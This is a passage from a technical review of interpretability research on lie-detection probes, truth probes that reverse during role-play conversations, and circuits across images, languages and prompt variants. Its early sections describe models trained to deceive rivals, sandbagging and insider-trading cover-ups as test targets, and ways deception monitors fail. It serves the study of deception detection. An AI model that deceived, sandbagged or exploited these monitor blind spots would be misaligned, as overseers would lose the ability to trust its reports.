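The standard probe scored worst, at 0.374, on a dataset in which the model's role pressures it to lie about facts it knows. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admits a problem with the 737 MAX, and the probe flags the admission as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to departures from the behavior expected in the role. The best of the 16 probes scored 0.697 on this dataset, far below a probe trained on it. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations usually contained the information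 that the transferred probes missed.

### Choosing a subspace before fitting the probe

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ask whether limiting the directions a probe can use helps it find the ones that transfer. They trained probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 231 replies from role-play scenarios with an opportunity to lie. They tested the probes on a trader's report that may hide the use of inside information, a later denial of having used it, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a task.

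They described each activation by its position along the 100 principal components of the role-play data. A greedy search then built a set of components one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. They always fitted the probe's weights to role-play data alone. The search stopped when no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001, usually after 8 to 15 components.

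The search uses labels from the target dataset, so its result is also a ceiling. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component. They had it describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of these separated denial or deflection from detailed disclosure.

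| Role-play probe restricted to | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full activation) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the ceiling for the trading report and 25% for sandbagging. On the later denial, the unrestricted probe already scored 0.874, which left little to improve.

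Simpler ways of choosing components failed. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked no better than using the full activation. Keeping the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the sandbagging data, then fitting their weights to role-play data, gave a score below chance. Some of these components presumably point towards deception in one dataset and towards honesty in the other.

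This is good evidence that the role-play data contain usable directions that an ordinary probe misses, but weaker evidence for a general deception direction. When the search used the full target data, no component was in the chosen sets for all three targets, and the two insider-trading sets had none in common. Different components could carry overlapping information, so a shared direction is still possible, but the search may instead have found a different useful combination for each target. The experiments cover one model and one training dataset, and the researchers didn't intervene on the components to check that the model uses them.

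### One direction, several directions or several labels

The most dramatic failures probably result more from how the data was labeled than from how models encode truth. "True", "honest", "what the user expects" and "what the instruction asked for" agree on most simple data but differ in the harder tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank actual lies in a game. The probes could tell the instructions apart even when the reply stated nothing that could be a lie. A high score on the training label therefore doesn't show that such a probe detects lies. The next section covers confounded labels like these and truth scores that reverse within a conversation.

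Sycophancy is more ambiguous because a confident expert might persuade the model. Its new answer would then be a change of mind rather than a lie, and a truth probe should score it as highly as an honest answer. The AUROC near 0.5 fits this explanation, as does the model deferring to the user more often when it had been less confident. But the sycophancy probe still separates the two cases, so the model still represents something about the conflict between the user's answer and its own. A transfer test alone can't establish whether that something is "this answer is false", represented in another format.

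Poulis and colleagues come closest to showing a change of encoding format. Their model judged statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", with either two or five cities listed. A probe trained on the short lists scored 0.57 on the long ones, while a probe refitted on the long lists scored 0.82. Both tasks label literal truth and use the same kind of fact. The researchers think that the model compares two cities directly but has to count five, so truth may depend on a different computation and be represented in a different place. The statements also differ in length, and the short-list probe could have learned a cue that the long lists lack.

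For simple statements, a mix of shared and domain-specific directions explains the results better than either kind alone. It accounts for both the strong transfer among the five kinds of truth and the specific directions that remain after the common ones are removed. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger conceded that the general direction might be a combination of other features rather than an elementary one, in which case it could fail on a kind of text that nobody has tried. Training on varied data reduces this risk and may explain why the harmful-intent probes in Gemma 2 transferred so well, but it can't cover a type of deception that nobody has thought to include.

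## Factuality scores that reverse during a conversation

A truth probe can give opposite scores to the same answer at different points in one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the chat model Gemma 3 27B. At the start, the probe scored "No" as more factual than "Yes" on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). After a conversation about the model's consciousness, it scored "Yes" higher. The model's own answers had mostly reversed too, which makes it hard to tell what the probe was measuring.

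### Questions, probe and margin

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", covered basic science and the model's identity. Their answers should not change with the conversation. Topic questions were about the subject of a particular conversation.

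They added each possible answer in turn, as if the model had given it, and recorded the activation at the token "Yes" or "No". This shows how the model processes both answers, including the one it would not have chosen. They then fitted a logistic probe to 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual, and kept the other 10% for testing.

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, before conversion into a probability. The *margin* over a set of questions is

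margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound. The question adds 3 − (−2) = 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

The subtraction removes any change that affects both answers equally. This is useful because even irrelevant context can noticeably shift a sentence's truth score, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Balancing the questions removes the effect of a bias toward "Yes" or "No". If the probe gave every "Yes" an extra point, questions with the correct answer "Yes" would gain a point and the others would lose one, so the changes would cancel. But the margin is a sum, so a few large reversals can outweigh many small correct differences. For example,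 three questions at +1 and one at −5 give a margin of −2.

### Opposite day

The researchers first tried a short script of three exchanges. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along by replying that it is not opposite day, and then answers two questions wrongly, saying for example that the Earth is larger than the sun.

After the announcement, the probe was much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers to held-out generic questions. After the two wrong answers, it ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

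Lampinen and colleagues did not take this as evidence that the model now represented different answers as factual. The probe could have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which was nearly always the factual one when there was no earlier conversation. They refitted the probe on generic questions asked both with an empty prompt and during opposite day, labeling the factual answers as factual in both. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong. The conversation experiments use this refitted probe.

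### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had written the model's side. The first, from earlier research, is about the model's consciousness. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centers in the body, and ends by calling itself a god.

In both conversations, the generic margin stayed positive while the topic margin became negative. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, in the first layers where the probe could reliably detect factuality, and continued through the later layers. The researchers chose the layer for their main results partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after these same conversations. This choice favored a stable generic margin, but the conditions ranked in the same order at the other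 layers.

The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered factually.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In the two conversations, the sign of the margin matched the model's behavior. Gemma still answered most generic questions correctly, and the margin for those questions stayed positive. It answered most consciousness questions and every chakra question incorrectly by the researchers' labels, and the margins for those questions became negative. A monitor based on this probe would therefore have rated the false answers as factual when the model began to give them.

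The labels for the consciousness questions are open to dispute because nobody can directly check whether a model has experiences. The chakra questions have less ambiguous answers, so they are the stronger case.

### Which contexts cause a reversal?

Gemma had not written either script. To test whether this mattered, the researchers gave Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, changing the messages only where those replies required it. The topic margin still reversed.

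In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The researchers also extended the chakra conversation with a final exchange in which the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. This moved the topic margin much of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the generic margin, even though accuracy on generic questions was still 94.8%. The size of the margin can therefore change without a matching change in the model's answers.

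Science-fiction stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. The researchers replayed exchanges in which the user asks for a story and the model writes one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the scores for related questions. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the tested model, changed them more. False claims in the context are therefore not enough to cause a full reversal, at least in these two stories.

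The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker pattern. The 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at following a long conversation. The researchers could not repeat the consciousness experiment on Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2% of the questions correctly even with an empty prompt.

Contrast-Consistent Search, another way of finding the direction, gave no better results. It uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a conversation, these directions often scored below chance, even on generic questions.

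### Steering with opposite effects

The probe is applied to an answer that is already in the text, so changing the activation there cannot change that answer. To test an intervention, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction at the token just before the answer. This direction predicts whether the correct answer to a generic question is yes. They added it to the activations while Gemma answered topic questions.

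With an empty prompt, the intervention made the model answer "Yes" more often, as expected. After the chakra conversation, the same intervention made it answer "No" more often. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

Adding a direction can have opposite effects in different contexts even if the direction's meaning stays the same. Suppose it always means "the correct answer is yes", and later layers output the correct answer with an empty prompt but the opposite one in the chakra role. Adding the direction would then produce more "Yes" answers in the first case and more "No" answers in the second. The experiment shows that the direction's effect depends on context, as the effects of sparse autoencoder latents do. It does not show whether the model uses the direction that the factuality probe found, which is a different direction at a different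 token.

### Role-play or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, rather than changing its beliefs. This would explain why the scores swing back and forth in an argument, partly recover when the model becomes its own critic, and change little after a story. They also cite the similarity between replayed conversations and Gemma's own, but this is weaker support, because a model that changed its beliefs in response to what it read could react to both in the same way.

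The researchers acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts, and did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals. They also note that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

Role-play does not always reverse truth scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical people and character types. They compared false statements that each character would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. One falsehood that Darwin would have believed is that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves.

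A system prompt was enough for the model to identify as the character in every identity test. Falsehoods the character believes then scored higher than those it rejects, but stayed below the range of true statements. Training the model on 300 replies in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, the trained model defended such claims only 14% of the time, though it often stayed in character.

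Other training had larger effects. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misaligned in unrelated areas, raised the factuality scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. More extensive character training raised the scores of the historical characters' false beliefs by 0.12.

The difference from the chakra result has no settled explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly scored statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen's team scored answers in the model's reply. But Sturgeon's team found similar results with statements placed in the reply. What the context contains may matter more. A prompt that describes Darwin need not mention the aether, while in the chakra script the model repeatedly makes claims about the subject of the later questions.

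### When truth and the expected answer have the same label

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu argues that a reversed truth score does not necessarily mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite.

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe for either one uses the same activations and labels and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Success on more ally trials cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

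On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with true bit 1, and s₀ its score on one with true bit 0. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for truth is

P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials with true bit 0, so the AUROC is

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

Either one score is higher than the other or the two are equal, so these expressions add up to 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

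Jayabahu found an average score of 0.006 in the last layer of Gemma-2-9B models that had learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial. A linear probe could still recover the true bit, since a truth probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low average therefore does not by itself show that training had taught the models to hide the truth. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, including labeled lies, so the improvement cannot be attributed to separating the labels alone.

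Two probes fitted only on truthful answers can also disagree. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and fitted a probe on truthful answers to allies under one of them. Without refitting, this probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. Probes refitted on ally trials for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000.

For one wording, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. When both were tested on the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The activations were the same for both, so the gap came entirely from the choice of probe. Refitting can work better, though. In a version of the game where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, one frozen probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

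In the main experiments, the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probes may simply detect a copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit, probes could still recover it in later layers, but none of those models deceived rivals reliably. In a reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the recovered direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may not use that direction.

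### Does the refitted factuality probe avoid this problem?

Lampinen and colleagues fitted their first probe only with an empty prompt, so it has nearly the same ambiguity as a probe fitted on ally trials. Their refitted probe largely avoids this ambiguity because the factual answer and the expected answer differ on opposite day. It also could not succeed by using a weighted sum of two signals, one for the expected answer and one for whether it is opposite day. The expected answer is false on opposite day and factual otherwise, so no such sum gives the right label in all four combinations. Jayabahu's objection therefore applies to the warm-up experiment, but not directly to the conversation results.

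Another label is still aliased, however: the answer that the model's current role presents as true. On opposite day, the speaker gives false answers as part of a game, and both sides know the real ones. In the chakra conversation, the speaker presents false claims as facts. Consider a question to which the factual answer is "No":

| Setting | Factual answer | Model's answer | Answer the role treats as true |
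|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakra conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

The fitting data include only the empty prompt and opposite day, where the factual answer and the role's view always agree. A probe that had learned the role's view would therefore pass every test on those data, but its scores would reverse in the chakra conversation. The probe's direction and meaning would stay the same, and its scores would correctly reflect that the role now treats a different answer as true.

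*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a probe can make this mistake in the same model, Gemma 3 27B. In one test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but need not say so. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.000 on examples of this kind, so it followed the character's belief rather than the facts. A similar probe scored 0.999 when its training data also included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. These added questions, which resemble opposite day, do not directly separate the facts from a character's beliefs, but the resulting probe did.

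That probe also worked when the model played characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The researchers placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt did not indicate whether an answer was true. The probe's average AUROC was 0.900. An earlier honesty probe scored 0.982 when each answer followed the prompt that produced it, but 0.201 in this test.

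A direction in Gemma 3 27B can continue to separate true from false answers while the model plays a character who denies the facts. It is less clear why Lampinen and colleagues' probe reversed despite similar training. Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions and short character prompts, and read the activations at the end of a full-sentence reply rather than at "Yes" or "No". Their probe also did much worse with some characters, scoring only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Long conversations might change the model's representation in ways that these prompts do not, or Lampinen's team may have found a less reliable direction.

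A score might also reflect whether the model keeps its answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a correctness probe on models' first answers and applied it unchanged to later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model corrected an answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 distinct questions where the model repeated a wrong one. The pattern did not hold on held-out questions for four other models, so this confound is worth checking for but is not a likely explanation of the Gemma results.

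### Separating changed content from changed format

Context can somewhat change how a model encodes truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the truth direction for individual statements with and without added context, and Jayabahu summarizes their result as a rotation and a change in size. But if factual and non-factual answers differ along a single direction, rotating that direction less than 90 degrees away from the probe's direction would shrink the margin between their scores without reversing it.

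A general reversal of the format would also have reversed the scores on the generic questions. A change of format could explain the chakra result only if the network reversed its encoding of truth for chakras but not for sound in space. A change of content is a simpler explanation, because someone in that role would dispute the facts about chakras but have no reason to dispute those about sound. The evidence therefore favors the view that the probe tracks what is true according to the role, although the experiments do not rule out a change of format limited to one topic.

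Refitting a truth probe on the chakra questions after the conversation would not show whether the model still represents the facts separately from the role's answers. The model contradicts the facts on all of these questions, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the role's answer and reversing it.

To distinguish the two explanations, a better test would also include chakra questions that the character answers correctly, such as whether the idea of chakras comes from India. If the model had reversed its encoding of truth for the whole topic, the original probe would rank the factual answer lower on every chakra question. If the encoding followed the character's view, the probe would do so only on questions the character gets wrong.

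Researchers could then refit a probe on the full mixture of questions and test it on a new conversation about another topic. If it succeeded, that would suggest the model still represents the facts alongside the role's view. Because both teams used Gemma 3 27B, an easier first step would be to run von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra conversation. If it still ranked the factual answers higher, the facts would have remained available throughout, and the original reversal would be due to the choice of probe. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers could change the activations along the probe's direction just before the model criticizes its earlier replies, and check whether it identifies different claims as false.

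## The same task given as an image, as text or in another language

It was hard to tell whether the chakra conversation had changed the content of Gemma's representations or only their format. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the content the same and changing only the form in which the model receives it. For example, they can ask a model to count the trees in a picture and in a list of the same objects, or give it the same paragraph in English and French.

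Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, did this with *vision-language models*, which accept both images and text. An image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, and a language model processes them alongside the vectors of the text tokens.

### Five tasks in two forms

The researchers wrote five tasks, each with a text version and an image version:

- **Counting:** how many objects of one kind are in a list or a picture
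- **Arithmetic:** a calculation such as 56 + 14, as text or as a picture of the same characters
- **Ordering:** the color of, say, the third object from the left, in a described or pictured row of four
- **Factual recall:** for example, which sport an athlete plays, given a name or a photograph
- **Sentiment:** whether a described or pictured scene is happy, sad or neutral

Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion weights, and Pixtral and Gemma 3, with 12 billion each, usually did better with text than with images. Gemma counted correctly for 89% of lists but 73% of pictures, and Qwen solved 99% of the written calculations but 68% of the pictured ones. Pixtral did better with images on two tasks, counting and ordering.

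The image and text versions of a task don't always give the model the same content. A name identifies the athlete, but the model has to recognize the person in a photograph. If it fails to, the athlete's identity is missing rather than encoded differently.

### Finding and dividing the circuits

The components in these circuits are attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. Patching every component separately would take far too many runs, so the researchers estimated the effects. They paired each prompt with a second prompt that has a different answer, and calculated

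importance = |(a′ − a) × g|

Here a is the component's activation on the first prompt and a′ is its activation on the second. The slope g is how much the logit difference between the two answers changes per unit of a, averaged over five inputs between the two prompts. If a′ − a is 2 and g is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. A single calculation gives the slopes for all components.

For each task, model and form, the researchers kept the smallest set of top-ranked components that had a faithfulness above 80% on other prompts. These circuits contained on average 7% of all components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens and therefore more positions to cover.

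They then divided each circuit by position. The *data* part covers the list or image, the *query* part covers the question, and the *answer* part covers the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they measured the overlap between the text and image circuits. As with sets of latents, this is the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. To correct for chance, they rescaled it so that 0% is the overlap expected from random circuits of the same sizes and 100% is a perfect match. They also tested whether the parts were interchangeable.

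| Part of the circuit | Overlap | Faithfulness after swapping the part |
|---|---|---|
| Data | near 0 | falls to the random baseline |
| Query | 12% | stays high |
| Answer | 38% | stays high |

The overall average overlap was 18%. This measure makes the circuits look more separate than a simple count would. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or about 18%. Unequal sizes also limit the score. If one circuit has 7 components for every 15 in the other, the overlap can't exceed 47%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

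### Swapping parts between circuits

In a swap, the researchers might keep the data and answer parts of a text circuit but replace its query part with the one from the image circuit. They still run the model on text and change only which components they ablate, without copying any activations from an image prompt. If faithfulness stays high, the components that matter for the question about an image are also enough for the question about text.

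Circuits with little overlap can do the same job because models contain redundant components. Suppose heads A and B both copy the count to the last token, and either is enough for the right answer. If A has a slightly larger effect on text and B on images, the text circuit will contain A and the image circuit will contain B. The two circuits have no overlap, but swapping them doesn't change the answer. Different circuits can also do the same job within text, for example on common and rare words.

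Nikankin and colleagues interpret their results this way, but the few shared components might instead account for most of the performance. A swap leaves these components in place, whereas the random parts used as a baseline usually lack them. Swapping only the components that the two circuits don't share would distinguish between the two explanations.

The data parts differ in function as well as in components. This swap was cruder, because a word in a list has no single matching patch in a picture. The researchers therefore left each swapped component active at every data position, and some of the drop in faithfulness may come from losing the distinction between positions. Even so, someone who had found the circuit on text would have learned little about how the model processes the image itself.

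### When image activations come to resemble text

To compare the activations directly, the researchers found each image patch's highest cosine similarity with any token of the matching text in the same layer. The average rose gradually with depth. High similarity often came only after later positions had received information from the image.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, found a similar delay with a transfer test. They connected an image encoder to Gemma-2-2B through a linear adapter and trained only the adapter. Because the language model's weights didn't change, they could still use the Gemma Scope SAEs, which had been trained on text. On image tokens, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the match between the latents' labels and the picture all converged around layer 18 of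 26.

But Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found a correspondence in much earlier layers. They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" in a small Gemma 3 model and adjusted a gray image until its activations pointed in the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed, giving it the category as a hint. From images made with layer 1, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons, for which guessing would give 25%. It did not recognize famous people from any layer's images, and without the hint it reliably recognized only animals. A failure could mean that the search didn't find a suitable image, so the results are a lower limit on the correspondence.

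The two findings may be compatible. Wybitul and colleagues first subtracted an average text activation from the text activations and the activation for a plain gray image from the image activations, which removes any constant difference between the two kinds of input. Suppose that text activations are t + c and image activations are m + c, where c is a concept's direction, with length 1, t and m are offsets of length 3, and all three vectors are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity is then 0.1 before subtracting the offsets and 1 afterwards. If later layers shrink both offsets to length 1, the similarity before subtraction rises to 0.5, although c stays the same.

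An SAE could therefore fail on images because its thresholds suit activations that contain t, even if the concept has the same direction in both forms. This can't be the full explanation, because in the middle layers of Gemma 3, the text vectors for "apple" and "orange" were closer to images of random noise than to photographs of either fruit, even after the subtraction. InternVL3, another vision-language model, didn't show this anomaly.

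### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues suspected that the text-like activations appear too late to be fully useful. To test this, they ran a model on an image and recorded the activations at the image's positions in a later layer. They then ran it again, replacing the activations in an earlier layer with the recorded ones. They call this *back-patching*. For counting in Gemma, copying from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best.

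Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, while no model gained more than 2.4 points on factual recall. The average is probably somewhat too high, because it uses the best of several hundred combinations of layers for each model and task. The gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard test, are less likely to be due to luck.

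These results are causal evidence that the encoding format affects the model's answers. Back-patching adds no outside information, because the later activations come from the same image and weights. It changes some answers by making the information available in a different form at an earlier layer.

Whether the resemblance to text causes the improvement is less certain. The image also gets more processing, because the copied activations pass through some of the layers twice. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and accuracy rose by less than it did for images in about 79% of cases. However, text prompts often had less room for improvement. Qwen, for example, already scored 99% on written calculations. Repeating the procedure lowered accuracy for all but one pair of model and task, which is better evidence that the improvement doesn't come simply from more processing.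 Back-patching may also help because later layers make explicit some information about the picture that is only implicit in earlier ones, such as which patches belong to the same object.

### Text that changes how a model represents an image

The format of an image's representation could also depend on the accompanying text. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 by putting a question before the image. The question has to come first because these models process their input in order, so later text can't affect the image's representation. The images were made for the study and showed simple colored shapes, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross.

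They first trained linear probes on the activations of each object to predict whether the question was about that object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text merely listed the objects.

A probe could succeed on questions such as "How many shapes are red?" by detecting that an object matches a word in the question. The spatial questions rule this out, because a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" names neither the shape above the square nor the other shape the probe must distinguish from it.

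The researchers then averaged the difference between an object's activations when the question was about it and when it wasn't. Adding this vector to an object's activations should make the model treat the object as relevant, and subtracting it should make the model treat the object as irrelevant. In Qwen, this changed correct answers as intended about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same length worked less often. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, though the spatial vector didn't work well on counting. Vectors from the artificial images also worked on 100 photographs.

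A second experiment measured how strongly the activations represent color and shape, using a direction for each color and each shape. The direction for red, for example, is the average activation for red objects minus the average for all objects, computed from images with no text. The instruction "Focus on the shape of each object" increased activations along the shape directions and had little effect along the color directions. In late layers, a spatial question about an object also strengthened the representation of that object's color and shape.

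To test whether this affects the answer, Song and colleagues held that object's activations fixed from a given layer onward. The model became less confident in the right color or shape, even when they fixed the activations only in the last layers. But fixing the activations stops all further processing at the object, so the drop in confidence can't be attributed to color and shape alone.

Song and colleagues call these effects recoding, but neither requires the model to represent existing content along a new direction. The first adds the information that the question is about this object. The second changes how strongly the model represents color or shape along directions that the researchers found without any text. A probe for red might need a different threshold after a question about color, but it could still rank red objects above others. The experiments covered only color and shape,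 mostly in artificial images.

### Shared features across languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic's interpretability team, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The team used a cross-layer transcoder, a model related to the SAE. Its latents reconstruct the outputs of MLP layers. Of the 27 latents in the parts of the circuit the team considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

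The team then suppressed the "opposite" latents and activated the "synonym" latents they had found with an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, so at least this part of the circuit works across languages. However, the intervention started to work only at about four times the latents' normal strength.

They also compared the latents active anywhere in a paragraph with those active in its translation. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs, especially in the middle layers, while latents near the input and output were much more specific to one language. English still had a special role, because the shared latents for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations.

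That role might come from the amount of English in the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. In their 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most multilingual latents regardless of the share of English, so the sharing doesn't depend on English being dominant. The pattern didn't appear in models with only four layers.

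### More overlap later in a text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that the overlap between the latents active on the English and French versions of a text grows as the text gets longer. This could be an artifact of counting every latent that is active anywhere in the text. Suppose some latents are each active on a random 1% of tokens. Their overlap would be about 5% between two 10-token texts and about 76% between two 200-token texts, regardless of content.

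To avoid this problem, the team compared single sentences. The first and last sentences of a paragraph are about equally long on average, so random activity should affect both equally. Last sentences usually overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did. But in unrelated English and French texts, first sentences overlapped more with each other than last sentences did.

The second result makes a general increase in shared activity an unlikely explanation. Latents that respond to the start of any text, for instance, could explain why unrelated first sentences overlap, but they would also raise the overlap between translated first sentences. The team thinks the model has a richer understanding later in a text, which fits the growing variety of activations described earlier. If so, how similarly the model represents two languages depends on how much context it has. Anthropic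 presents this as preliminary, like thoughts a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### One language in two alphabets

Serbian allows a more exact comparison because it is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compares the active SAE latents in Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. When only the alphabet changed, the latents active at the last token had an average overlap of 0.73. The overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences.

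Karne then selected latents with topic labels, such as "diseases and conditions", that were active on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian version. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a latent was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
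| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The selection favors English and Russian, so the measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, as Karne acknowledges. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this bias. In layer 53, the latents missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones, although the language, wording and meaning were identical.

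As with the "living room" latent that was inactive on French, a miss might mean that the network encodes the topic in another direction, or that it represents the topic more weakly and leaves the latent just below its threshold. A topic probe fitted on English and tested on both alphabets would help distinguish these explanations. The misses were more common where the network had probably seen less training text, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of pages in a large public collection of web text, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic. The labels didn't indicate these gaps, so a latent used to detect harmful content in English may miss the same content in a less common language or alphabet.

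## Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

Researchers have also tested circuits on small changes to the input, such as an extra clause or a different position in a list. These alter how the input looks far less than switching from text to images or from one alphabet to another. Two tasks appear in many of these tests. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "After John and Mary reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In *entity binding*, the model has to remember which things belong together. Given "The coin is in box A and the leaf is in box B. Box A contains the", it should answer "coin".

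### Names that occur twice

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model. According to the paper, the circuit finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

This algorithm should fail if both names occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on such prompts by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. They also tested a third version, in which Mary's name occurs three times. They measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, and divided the circuit's difference by the full model's to get the circuit's faithfulness.

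| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

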